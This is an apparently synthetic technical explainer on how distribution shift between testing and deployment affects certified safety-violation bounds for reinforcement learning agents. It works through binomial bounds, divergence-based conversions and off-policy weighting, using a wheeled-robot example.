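# How distribution shift between training and deployment loosens safety bounds for reinforcement learning agents

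## What a certified violation bound says and what it assumes

A certified violation bound is an upper limit on how often a reinforcement learning agent will break a given safety rule. Engineers need such a limit because training an agent to collect a reward does not by itself prevent dangerous behaviour. The bound is computed from test runs and comes with a stated confidence that it is correct. It applies to the conditions of those runs. Any difference between those conditions and the ones the agent meets later is called distribution shift, and it can make the bound wrong or force engineers to raise it so far that it is of little use.

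The standard model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. The transition kernel, p, gives these probabilities. The start-state distribution, μ, gives the probability that an episode begins in each state, and the policy, π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete run of the policy from a start state to the end of the episode, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it. Testers usually don't know μ or p, but they can run the system and observe what happens.

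A safety rule classifies each rollout as safe or unsafe. Often the rule lists forbidden states, but it can also apply to a rollout as a whole. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a set horizon must stay under a limit. No single state shows whether the vehicle has broken this rule. The statistics use only whether each rollout violates the rule, and the violation probability is the true probability that a rollout does so.

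Suppose a small wheeled robot has 20 steps to reach a goal and must not enter a marked hazard zone. Its engineers fix the policy, run it 3,000 times and see no violations. They can then certify, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of rollouts violate the rule.

### From clean rollouts to a bound

Write q for the violation probability. If the rollouts are independent, all N of them come out clean with probability (1 − q)^N, which shrinks as q grows. So look for the value ε at which a clean sample would have probability exactly δ:

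(1 − ε)^N = δ, and therefore ε = 1 − δ^(1/N).

If q were larger than ε, a clean sample would have a probability below δ. An engineer who certifies ε whenever the sample is clean therefore has at most a δ chance of certifying a limit that is too low. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) proves this result for the rollouts of a reinforcement learning policy. With N = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, it gives ε = 0.000998, which rounds to the robot's 0.1%.

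For small ε, the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/N. At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit after N clean runs is about 3/N. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

The 95% is the probability, over all the samples of 3,000 rollouts that the engineers might have drawn, that the procedure yields a correct limit. It is not the probability that this particular robot is safe. Raising the confidence to 99.9% raises the robot's limit only to 0.23%. Lowering the limit takes many more rollouts, because ε is inversely proportional to N, and a limit of 0.01% would take some 30,000 rollouts without a violation. The limit is also per rollout. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the next 1,000 rollouts would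 contain at least one violation with probability 63%.

Many test campaigns are not clean. For k violations in N rollouts the argument is the same, with "no violation" replaced by "k violations or fewer", and the bound is the ε that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) = δ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i rollouts out of N. This is the one-sided form of an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and k = 0 gives back the clean formula. One violation among the robot's 3,000 rollouts would have put the limit at 0.16%. Three would have put it at 0.26%, and ten at 0.56%, against an observed rate of 0.33%.

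Software computes the same number as a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this form in *CORE-RL* to test agents whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. One of their agents, a simulated four-legged walker, had no safety violation in 10,000 episodes, and its certified limit was 0.0004. The formula alone would give 0.00023 at their 90% confidence, but the limit is higher because it includes a correction for certifying several noise settings at once. GS, Ravi and colleagues chose Clopper–Pearson because the usual approximations can fall well short of their stated confidence when the true rate is near 0 or 1, and safety testers hope for a violation rate near 0. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports the common complaint that exact intervals are wide and often cover the truth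 noticeably more often than their nominal level. Still, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) point out in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that the one-sided bound is the best available without adding artificial randomness to the calculation.

### The scenario approach

Many papers on certified reinforcement learning derive these formulas from the scenario approach, a method from control engineering that Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2006. An engineer wants the best design subject to a probabilistic constraint, for instance that the design breaks a rule under random conditions at most 0.1% of the time. Problems of this form are usually intractable. The scenario approach replaces the probabilistic constraint with N sampled cases, requires the design to obey the rule in all of them, and then bounds the chance that it will break the rule in a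 new case. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes the method's main attraction as requiring only convexity, a condition on the shape of the problem, and leaving only N to choose. A case can be a whole disturbance sequence, as in the predictive controllers that *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes. For a reinforcement learning agent, a case is a rollout.

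The required N grows with the number of adjustable parts in the design, since a design with many of them can fit the sampled cases by luck. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which 15 decision variables, a limit of 0.1% and a confidence of 99.999% require more than 200,000 samples under Calafiore and Campi's formula. A finished policy has no adjustable parts, so about 11,500 rollouts without a violation support the same limit at the same confidence.

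### Violation probability and expected cost

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning bounds expected cost rather than the probability of a violation. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step carries a cost, and the policy must keep the expected total cost under a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this among the most popular formulations, partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward and the same algorithms can handle both. But policies with the same expected cost can have very different violation probabilities. Suppose each step in the hazard zone costs 1. A robot that enters the zone in one rollout out of 100 and stays there for all 20 steps has an expected cost of 0.2 and a violation probability of 1%. A robot that enters for a single step in one rollout out of five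 has the same expected cost but a violation probability of 20%.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on violation probability, although with a suitable choice of cost the first implies the second. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality behind that implication: the violation probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, because every violating rollout contains at least one. If each unsafe step costs 1, an expected-cost limit of 0.001 would therefore keep the robot's violation probability within 0.1%. But it would also rule out a policy that enters the zone in one rollout out of 10,000 and stays there for all 20 steps, because that policy's expected cost is 0.002, even though its violation probability is only 0.01%.

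Bounding an expected cost from samples also requires knowing the largest cost a rollout can have, because any finite sample could miss a rare, enormous cost. If a rollout can have at most 20 unsafe steps, the general expected-cost bound of Vincent and colleagues, applied to the robot's 3,000 clean rollouts, limits the expected number of unsafe steps per rollout to 0.45. The inequality converts that limit into a violation bound of 45%, whereas bounding the violation probability directly from the same data gave 0.1%.

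### What has to stay the same

The bound ε depends on μ, p and π, although none of them appears in its formula, because together they determine how likely each possible rollout is. The certificate carries over to deployment if rollouts there come from the same start-state distribution, transition kernel and policy, over the same horizon. When Cloete and colleagues cut the maximum length of their episodes from 100 steps to 21, they computed the bound from rollouts of the new length. The robot's certificate likewise covers only 20 steps.

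Prashant and Easwaran call it "a trivial assumption" that the sampled trajectories represent those at deployment, and for the proof it is trivial. Vincent and colleagues, whose rollouts come from a simulator, assume that the simulator reproduces the real dynamics exactly and that successive runs are independent, but they concede that neither assumption will ever hold exactly in practice. Their view is the better guide for anyone about to deploy an agent. Prashant and Easwaran's introduction lists several ways the assumption can fail, and in the conference abstract of the work, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they attribute the looseness of bounds in practice to biased exploration, transition perturbations and differences between training and deployment. Each of these alters at least one of the three ingredients.

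Biased exploration means that the test data come from a different policy than the one deployed. While an agent is learning, it takes some actions at random, and a person or a safety filter may step in to prevent harm. Suppose the engineers had counted the robot's last 3,000 training runs, in which a technician twice stopped it just short of the hazard zone. The 0.1% bound would then apply to the partly trained robot with a technician standing by, but the deployed robot acts differently and reaches different states. Choosing among policies also weakens the guarantee, even when every test run is fair. If engineers test several candidates and deploy the one with the lowest bound, they favour candidates that had lucky samples. Vincent and colleagues show that with m candidates the confidence can drop to (1 − δ)^m, which is about 60% for ten candidates at 95%.

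Perturbed transitions change the kernel, for example when the floor is wet, the tyres have worn or motor commands arrive late. The robot's starting states and policy stay the same, but its actions have different effects. GS and colleagues imitate such changes by scaling mass and friction up and down by a quarter and by delaying actions by up to five steps.

A change in the start states, with the same physics and policy, is a case of covariate shift. Some situations become more common, but what follows from each is the same as before. Suppose 1% of the robot's test runs, 30 in all, began in a narrow corridor beside the hazard zone, and the customer's robots always begin there. Only those 30 runs are evidence about the new conditions, and because all 30 finished without a violation, they support an upper limit of 9.5% on the violation rate.

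A move to a new building can alter both start states and transitions. A change in the transition kernel, or in the set of environments the agent meets, is usually called environment shift, and it creates a problem even for engineers who have prepared for variety. If they draw a new floor friction at random for every test run, the 0.1% bound applies to the average over frictions. It can hold even if the policy fails every time on the slipperiest 0.05% of floors, and a customer with such a floor would get a robot that always fails. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that scenario methods bound the violation probability under the distribution that supplied the samples, and do not by themselves certify one fixed system that was not drawn from that distribution.

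### Loose bounds and invalid bounds

Researchers and engineers use "loose" for at least two different defects of a bound, and readers easily mistake a third, more serious defect for looseness.

An upper bound can be correct and still lie far above the true violation probability. If the robot really fails once in a million rollouts, its 0.1% bound is a thousand times too high, only because the sample is small. The way a bound is derived can also make it loose. Cloete and colleagues start from a policy with a certified bound of 0.009 and derive a bound for a modified policy before running it. When they allowed the new policy to give any action up to about 1.25 times its old probability, the derived bound reached 1, which any policy satisfies. Bounds computed from 1,000 test rollouts of the modified policies stayed near 0.025 over the same range.

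Prashant and Easwaran define looseness differently, as the gap between the lower and upper bounds they compute on the violation probability. Three violations in the robot's 3,000 rollouts would give a two-sided 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.29%, which is too wide to show whether the policy is nearly harmless. The gap can be wide even when the upper bound is nearly exact, because the true rate may be just below that bound. In that case, an engineer who cares only about the worst case has no reason to object to the wide gap.

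A bound is invalid when its assumptions fail at deployment, because the true violation probability may then exceed it. In one of GS and colleagues' simulated navigation tasks, an agent had a certified limit of 3.3% on its chance of failing, where failing meant either missing the goal or breaking the safety rule. Adding noise to the agent's actions barely changed the limit. When noise of the same intensity was also added to its observations, the agent failed in 68% of 10,000 new episodes, and the recomputed limit was 69%. Each limit is valid for the conditions it was computed for, but applying the 3.3% limit to the agent with noisy observations would greatly understate its risk of failure.

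Distribution shift affects a certified bound's validity before its looseness. The bound was computed before deployment, so it does not widen when the floor gets wet, but the probability that it is correct changes. Vincent and colleagues show how to calculate that probability. Suppose the robot's violation probability is 0.02% in testing and 0.12% at the customer's site. A test campaign of 3,000 rollouts has a 55% chance of producing no violations, in which case the engineers certify a bound of 0.1%, which is too low for the site. One or more violations would raise the bound to at least 0.16%, which is high enough. The real confidence is therefore 45% instead of the certified 95%, and the engineers cannot detect the difference from 3,000 rollouts without a violation.

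Some shifts make a bound more likely to hold. In one of Vincent and colleagues' experiments with a simulated running robot, a change in the spread of start positions had this effect on their bound on a high quantile of cost. But an engineer who doesn't know the direction of the shift has to allow for a harmful one, which loosens the bound. The simplest repair is to assume that deployment adds at most some fixed amount to the violation probability and to raise the bound by that amount. If the engineers allow one percentage point, the robot's limit goes from 0.1% to 1.1%. The new limit is valid wherever the allowance is large enough, but it is eleven times higher, even for customers whose floors are dry. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that a precise allowance may be hard to specify, and the rollouts that produced the original bound contain no information about it.

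## How much a given shift adds to the bound

If the engineers know or assume how much the customer's site differs from their test site, they can convert the robot's 0.1% limit into a limit for the customer's site. How far the limit rises depends on the size of the difference and on how they measure it.

P is the distribution of rollouts in testing, and P′ is the distribution at deployment. The violation probability is q under P and q′ under P′. Each conversion below gives an upper bound on q′ that increases with q when q is small. If the certified ε is at least as large as q, engineers can substitute ε for q and still have an upper bound on q′. The new bound has the same 95% confidence as the old one because the conversion involves no further sampling.

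### Total variation and the largest density ratio

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to any one event. A violation is one such event, so

q′ ≤ q + TV.

A total variation distance of 1% raises the robot's limit to 1.1%, just as the fixed allowance of Vincent and colleagues did. But a cap on total variation applies to every safety rule, because it limits the change in the probability of any event, while their allowance limits only the rise in one rule's violation probability. The two sides of the inequality are equal when the shift moves probability only from clean rollouts to violating ones. This would happen if a forklift at the customer's site pushed the robot into the hazard zone in 1% of runs, all of which would otherwise have been clean.

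The density ratio of a rollout, w, is how many times likelier that rollout is at deployment than in testing. Let M be the largest value of w. Then P′(τ) ≤ M·P(τ) for every rollout τ, and adding up over the violating rollouts gives

q′ = Σ P′(τ) ≤ M Σ P(τ) = M q.

With continuous states, the sums become integrals. The two sides are equal when every violating rollout has the ratio M. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) calls M the "relative variation distance".

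One shift can produce very different limits under the two formulas. In testing, 1% of the robot's runs began in the narrow corridor beside the hazard zone. Suppose 2% begin there at the customer's site and nothing else changes. Corridor runs are then twice as likely as before and all other runs slightly less likely, so M is 2 and the ratio formula gives a limit of 0.2%. The total variation distance is 1%, which gives a limit of 1.1%. Both limits are correct, and the engineers may use the smaller one. The total variation limit is larger because it allows for all the additional corridor runs ending in the hazard zone. The ratio formula uses the fact that the certificate excludes this case. If corridor runs always failed, the violation probability in testing would have been at least 1%, which is more than the certificate allows.

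### Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergence

M depends on the single rollout whose probability grows most, however rare that rollout is. Two other common measures average over rollouts instead. The chi-square divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² over the rollouts in testing. To turn it into a bound, let V equal 1 for a violating rollout and 0 for a clean one. Because w averages 1 in testing, q′ − q is the average of (w − 1)(V − q). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the root mean squares of its two factors, and the root mean square of V − q is √(q(1 − q)). Hence

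q′ ≤ q + √(χ² · q(1 − q)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of deployment from testing is the average of ln w over the rollouts at deployment. It leads to a bound through an argument that Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, apply to a broad class of divergences. They wanted prediction intervals that keep their stated reliability when the data change, but the reasoning works equally well for violations. Sorting rollouts into two groups, violating and clean, discards information, and discarding information can never increase a divergence. The divergence between the two-outcome distributions is therefore at most the divergence between the full ones:

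q′ ln(q′/q) + (1 − q′) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL.

The bound is the largest q′ that satisfies this inequality. It has no simple formula, but bisection finds it quickly. The same two-outcome reduction yields the chi-square formula. Cauchois and colleagues define the chi-square divergence as half the value used here, so their formula has an extra factor of 2 under the root.

The table applies the four conversions to the robot's limit and to a limit ten times lower. Its last column gives how many clean test rollouts engineers would need to certify 0.1% at deployment, again with 95% confidence. Without shift, they would need about 3,000.

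| Shift | Converted limit | From ε = 0.1% | From ε = 0.01% | Clean rollouts for 0.1% at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio M = 2 | Mε | 0.2% | 0.02% | 6,000 |
| Chi-square divergence 0.1 | ε + √(χ² · ε(1 − ε)) | 1.1% | 0.33% | 300,000 |
| KL divergence 0.01 | largest q′ in the inequality above | 0.8% | 0.38% | 180 million |
| Total variation distance 1% | ε + TV | 1.1% | 1.01% | no number is enough |

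The measures can be compared fairly on the doubling of corridor starts, but not across the rows, which use different shifts and units. The doubling has a chi-square divergence of 0.0101 and a KL divergence of 0.0039. Starting from ε = 0.1%, the density ratio gives a limit of 0.2%, the chi-square formula 0.42%, the KL formula 0.49%, and total variation 1.1%.

### Why low limits are expensive

Cutting ε tenfold cuts the ratio limit tenfold, but the chi-square limit falls only by a factor of about three and the total variation limit hardly changes. This difference matters most at low violation probabilities, where safety engineers usually work. To plan tests, they have to work backwards from the limit they want at deployment to the one they must certify in testing. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, credits Jiang and Guan with expressions for this inverse conversion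 under both chi-square and KL divergence. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives the chi-square version in closed form and notes that the KL version requires a one-dimensional search.

With a density ratio of 2, the engineers must certify that the risk in testing is at most half the target. If the target is small compared with the chi-square divergence χ², they must certify roughly the square of the target divided by χ². For a target of 0.1% and a χ² of 0.1, that is 0.001%, a hundredth of the target. Under a KL constraint, the permitted risk in testing shrinks exponentially as the target falls, which explains the 180 million rollouts. If the total variation distance is 1%, the shift alone could cause more violations than a 0.1% target allows.

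Heinlein and colleagues tested the same effect on 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For each measure, they chose the reference distribution that minimized the largest distance to any of the 25. They calculated the highest risk a design could have under the reference if its risk had to stay within 1% under all 25. The limit was 0.49% with the density ratio, 0.03% with chi-square, and zero with total variation or KL divergence. In this example, the density ratio did best for every target below 40%.

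A disadvantage of the ratio is that, for two normal distributions, it grows without limit if the tails of the reference are too thin. This is why the reference distribution in the example needed a standard deviation of 2.03, wider than any of the 25. Suppose the robot's start positions vary around the same point with a standard deviation of 20 cm in testing and 10 cm at the site. M is then 2. If the spreads are swapped, M is infinite, even though the two distributions overlap just as much. Before collecting data, engineers can therefore plan to vary the test conditions more widely than they expect conditions at the site to vary.

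Rényi divergences lie between chi-square and the largest ratio. They use the average of w^a in testing, for some power a greater than 1, which Hölder's inequality turns into a bound proportional to q^(1 − 1/a). At a = 2 the bound shrinks with the square root of q, much like the chi-square bound. As a grows, the bound approaches Mq. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) uses this family to study how rare-event probabilities respond to changes in a model's parameters. The family offers a compromise when M is infinite but very large ratios are rare enough for the average to be finite.

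### Density ratios over a whole episode

Engineers rarely know the density ratio of an entire rollout, but they may know how much each step can change. Theorem 4 of SPoRt, the method of Cloete and colleagues, converts limits on the steps into a limit on the whole. Let μ, π and p describe testing, as before, and let μ′, π′ and p′ be their counterparts at deployment. Suppose that

μ′(s) ≤ α₀ μ(s) for every start state s, and

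π′(a|s) p′(s′|a,s) ≤ α_t π(a|s) p(s′|a,s) for every state s, action a and next state s′, at each step t from 1 to T.

Then the violation probability at deployment is at most ε · α₀ · α₁ · … · α_T.

The proof uses the ratio formula above. A rollout's probability is the probability of its start state multiplied by the probabilities of each action and next state. The ratio of a rollout's probabilities under the two sets of conditions is therefore a product of one ratio for the start and one for each step. No rollout's density ratio can exceed α₀ · α₁ · … · α_T, so M is at most that product.

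Cloete and colleagues give a longer proof. They choose a set of states for each step and track the probability that the agent is in the chosen set at every step. They show by induction that this probability grows by at most a factor equal to the product of the ratios so far, then sum over all the mutually exclusive sequences of sets that amount to a violation. This proof starts from a weaker condition, which limits only the total probability of arriving in each state and might therefore hold with smaller ratios. But checking that condition requires knowing the transition probabilities, and the method is for agents whose environment is unknown, so Cloete and colleagues limit the ratio separately for every action and next state.

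When only the policy changes, p cancels from both sides of the step condition and the start factor α₀ is 1. The bound is then ε·α^T, where α is the largest ratio of action probabilities. An engineer can compute α from the two policies without running the new one, so the theorem is most useful for adjusting a certified policy before any further tests. If recorded runs are available, the engineer can weight each run by its own ratio instead of applying the largest one to all of them.

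The theorem also applies to changed physics, provided that every possible perturbation is known to satisfy the ratio limits (Cloete et al., appendix). That condition is hard to check for a real robot, because an engineer would have to compare the probabilities of individual next states on the test floor and on the customer's floor. Changes in transitions measured by total variation add up over an episode instead of multiplying.

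The product grows quickly. Over the robot's 20 steps, a ratio of 1.05 at each step multiplies the bound by 2.7, from 0.1% to 0.27%. A ratio of 1.25 multiplies it by 87, to 8.7%, and a ratio of about 1.41 raises it to 100%. Longer episodes can tolerate less change. With a ratio of 1.05, the robot's bound reaches 100% after about 142 steps. If the customer accepts a bound of 1%, the ratio can be as high as 1.12 over 20 steps but only 1.023 over 100 steps. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend the bound for tasks with few steps.

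### Artificial probability mass

Cloete and colleagues explain in their appendix why the product is usually far too high. In any given state, the true probabilities of all combinations of action and next state add up to 1. If each is multiplied by 1.25, they add up to 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is what Cloete and colleagues call "artificial probability mass", which corresponds to nothing that can happen. Each further step multiplies the whole total by 1.25 again, including the artificial part. After 20 steps, the inflated probabilities of all rollouts add up to 87, while the true ones still add up to 1. The bound is the part of that 87 that falls on violating rollouts.

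They also claim that the bound is tight only if every ratio is 1, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the robot enters the hazard zone only if it steers left at all 20 steps, and the certified policy steers left with probability 0.708 at each step. Its violation probability is 0.708^20, or 0.1%. A new policy that always steers left has a ratio of 1/0.708, about 1.41, and violates the rule in every rollout, which is the maximum rate the bound allows. The artificial mass falls entirely on rollouts with a right turn, which never violate the rule, so it does not inflate the bound. Therefore, no formula that uses only ε, T and the largest ratio can improve on ε·α^T in general.

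Most violations take fewer than 20 unlucky actions. Suppose the robot passes the hazard zone at step 7, and its action there is the only one that matters. A new policy with a ratio of 1.25 can raise the violation probability by at most a quarter, from 0.1% to 0.125%. The theorem still gives 8.7%, because it also multiplies by the ratios of the 19 irrelevant steps. An engineer who could prove that those steps are irrelevant could use the lower limit, but the proof would require knowledge of the environment that the method does not assume.

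### The reach-avoid experiment

Cloete and colleagues tested the bound in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Their agent had to reach a circular goal without first entering a circular hazard, and running out of time also counted as a violation. They trained a base policy to succeed reliably while keeping its actions fairly random. They then used about 10,000 rollouts to certify a bound of 0.009 for this policy, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷.

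To keep the number of steps low, they had the agent make decisions one-tenth as often as the simulator's default and cut the maximum episode length to 21 steps. A shorter limit reduces the exponent in ε·α^T, but it also gives the agent less time to reach the goal, which can raise ε. For every ratio above 1 that they plotted, the bound was lowest at some length between 0 and 100 steps. They chose 21 because the bound stayed below 1 up to a ratio of about 1.25, higher than for any other length.

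Cloete and colleagues compared two new policies meant to make the agent faster. They trained one separately, with no regard for the hazard, and it drove straight at the goal. They trained the other with Projected PPO, their variant of a standard training algorithm. At each step, before either policy acted, a program replaced its action probabilities with the closest set that stayed within the permitted ratio of the base policy's. The limited policy also had to be less random than the base policy in every dimension of its actions, because the ratio of two normal distributions has no finite maximum if the new one is wider.

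The tests covered several permitted ratios between 1 and 100, with 1,000 episodes at each. With Projected PPO, the test bound was still near 0.025 at a ratio of 100, although the derived bound already reaches 1 at a ratio of 1.25. The policy that ignored the hazard became much more dangerous as the permitted ratio rose, and at 100 its average path crossed the hazard. The same ratio was harmless for one policy and dangerous for the other because it limits how much the behaviour may change, but not whether the change leads towards the hazard.

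The gain in speed was small at ratios where the derived bound was still informative. At a ratio of 1.12, the derived bound was 0.1, about eleven times the base bound, and the average successful episode shortened from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At a ratio of 100, Projected PPO shortened the average to about 12 steps, but the derived bound had stopped being informative at much smaller ratios.

Sample size complicates the comparison between the derived bound and the test bounds. At a ratio of 1, the new policy is identical to the base policy, but the base bound is 0.009 and the test bound is about 0.025 because the base bound comes from about 10,000 rollouts and the test bound from 1,000. Even 1,000 episodes without a violation would give a bound of 0.016 at the confidence used for the base policy, so the test bounds could not have been much lower however safe the new policies were.

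Up to a ratio of about 1.05, the derived bound is below 0.025, so the theorem gives a tighter bound than testing on 1,000 new episodes, and gives it before the new policy has acted. At 1.25, the derived bound is about 40 times the test bound. It probably exceeds the true violation probability by an even larger factor, because the test bound is itself too high. The flatness of the test bounds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Cloete and colleagues reused the same random seeds for the actions at every ratio, so the results are not independent.

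### When the ratio is infinite

A density ratio divides a rollout's probability in deployment by its probability in testing. If deployment can produce a rollout that had zero probability in testing, the ratio is infinite, and so are the chi-square and KL divergences of deployment from testing. This happens easily. A robot may start in a loading bay where no test run could begin. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state gives every other action zero probability, so any change to the policy makes the ratio infinite. The same problem arises when the physics changes in a deterministic simulator, such as the one Vincent and colleagues used. If a wet floor moves the robot to a slightly different position, that position had zero probability on the dry floor.

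Total variation can still give a useful limit if the new situations are rare. Suppose at most 2% of runs at the site begin in the loading bay, and the rest are like the test runs. Even if every loading-bay run fails, the violation probability is at most 2.1%.

Another approach is to assume that new situations are close to old ones. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For the robot, let the distance between two rollouts be the widest gap between their paths at any step. If all 3,000 test runs stayed at least 10 cm from the hazard zone, the engineers can certify, as before, that at most 0.1% of runs under test conditions come closer. If the Wasserstein distance between testing and deployment is 1 mm, at most 1% of the probability can move 10 cm or more, because otherwise the average would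 exceed 1 mm. At most 1.1% of runs at the site therefore enter the hazard zone, even if no path there exactly matches a path in testing.

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) gives a guarantee for regions that a system's trajectories should not leave. The term it adds for the shift depends on the Wasserstein distance between the original and deployment distributions, divided by the deviation that the design tolerates around each sampled trajectory. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses the same distance to extend a guarantee on a controller's expected loss, with a penalty that depends on how vulnerable the controller is to the shift. Both guarantees cover only deployment distributions within a user-supplied distance of the original one.

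Without any such assumption, no limit below 100% is possible. For example, two customers' robots might always start in a loading bay, where no test run started. The robot never fails on the first customer's level floor, but the second customer's floor slopes into the hazard zone and every run there ends in a violation. Any limit below 100% is therefore wrong for the second customer. The engineers' test data have the same distribution in both cases, so any procedure that computes a limit from those data gives limits with the same distribution for both customers. A procedure with 95% confidence for every possible customer must therefore give both a limit of 100% in at least 95% of test campaigns, however many rollouts each campaign contains.

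The same difficulty appears outside robotics. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) studies electric vehicles that together serve as a battery and whose departure patterns can change after the operator collects data. It calls provable guarantees "extremely challenging" unless the old and new distributions are connected in some way. Cauchois and colleagues call choosing a suitable amount of shift a longstanding problem.

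## Correcting for biased exploration and data collection

When only the policy differs between testing and deployment, engineers can often use the two policies to calculate the shift instead of assuming it. But they can't learn from this calculation what happens in states that the test runs rarely reached.

### Rarely visited states

Suppose the robot can reach its goal through corridor A or corridor B and chooses between them with its first action. The policy used for testing picks A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time. All 3,000 test rollouts were clean, 2,940 in A and 60 in B. The deployed agent uses each corridor half the time and drives inside them exactly as before. A rollout through B is now 0.5/0.02 = 25 times as likely as in testing, and a rollout through A is about half as likely. The largest density ratio is therefore 25, which raises the robot's limit from 0.1% to 2.5%.

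Bounding each corridor separately gives a similar answer. To keep 95% confidence overall, the engineers allow each bound a 2.5% chance of error. The limits are then 0.125% for A and 6.0% for B, which average about 3%. This is higher than the earlier 2.5% limit because it allows for both corridors being at their limits at once, which is less plausible given the clean sample.

Corridor B accounts for almost all of either figure. For a clean sample, the ratio method gives about (0.5 × N/n) × (3/N) = 1.5/n, where N is the total number of runs and n is the number through B. Because N cancels, more runs through A don't lower the result. The table shows the effect of adding clean runs through B to the 2,940 through A.

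| Clean rollouts in B | Density-ratio bound | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.50% | 0.67% |
| 1,500 | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| 2,940 | 0.05% | 0.13% |

About 1,440 extra runs through B restore the original limit of 0.1%. With the old mix of corridors, the engineers would need about 75,000 runs in total. They can fix the number of runs in each corridor in advance, because this never makes a sample with no violations more likely for a given average violation probability.

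They also don't need to explore the whole building. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, evaluating a policy requires data only along the trajectories it produces. Finding the best policy is harder, because it requires data along the best policy's trajectories too.

The 2.5% figure is valid only if the robot behaves the same way inside each corridor in deployment as it did during data collection. If the deployed robot also drives faster in B, the 60 slow runs no longer represent its behavior there.

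### Weighting rollouts from another policy

An agent that explores during training may differ from the deployed one at every step. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a target policy would perform from the recorded rollouts of another, called the behaviour policy. The basic method gives each rollout the importance weight

w = Π (from t = 1 to T) π′(a_t|s_t) / π(a_t|s_t),

where π is the behaviour policy and π′ the target. The start-state and transition probabilities cancel, as they do in the policy ratio of Cloete and colleagues. If V is again 1 for a violating rollout and 0 for a clean one, the average of wV over the recorded rollouts is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's violation probability, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the target might take.

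Suppose the robot in training takes its intended action with probability 0.9 at each step and some other action otherwise, while the deployed robot always takes the intended one. A 20-step training rollout with no exploratory actions has a weight of (1/0.9)^20 = 8.2, and every other rollout has a weight of zero. About 365 of 3,000 rollouts would have nonzero weight, and if no rollout violated the rule, the limit is 0.82%. With 100 steps, about one rollout in 38,000 would have no exploratory actions, so 3,000 rollouts would probably include no usable ones.

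The weights average 1 at any horizon, but they become more uneven as the horizon grows. If the mean square of the weight for a single step is 1.1 in every state, the mean square of the product over T steps is 1.1^T, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 13,800 for 100. A few rollouts then account for most of the total weight, and the estimate depends on whether the sample includes them.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) considers an extreme case in which the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random and the target policy always takes one particular action in each state. A moderately large set of random data should be enough to evaluate any such target, yet the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon. With two possible actions per step, only about one in a million 20-step rollouts matches the target at every step. Importance sampling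 discards all the others, although many of them pass through the same states and contain the target's action at most steps.

Statisticians turn a weighted average into a bound by adding a margin for sampling error. According to *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), the margin generally depends on either the largest possible weight, as in Hoeffding's inequality, or the mean square of the weights, as in Bernstein's. For the clean two-corridor data, the weighted average is zero, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 56%. A version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the sample variance gives 7.2%. Both limits are looser than the 2.5% from multiplying the clean-sample limit by the largest ratio.

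Weighting is more useful when the sample contains violations from conditions that are less common at deployment than in testing. If 30 of the 3,000 rollouts had violated the rule, all in corridor A, the violation bound in testing would be about 1.4%, and multiplying it by 25 would give 34%. The weighted bound would count each of those violations as about half a violation and come to 7.9%.

### Which way clipping errs

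Clipping replaces any weight above a chosen cap with the cap. This reduces the variance of the estimate but also lowers its expected value. The lower value only makes a lower bound on reward more cautious, but it can make an upper bound on violations too low, so an unsafe agent may appear safe.

Suppose the engineers cap the weights in the two-corridor example at 10. A violation in B then counts as 10 instead of the correct 25. If every run through B violated the rule, the deployed agent would violate it in 50% of its runs, but the clipped estimate would average 20%.

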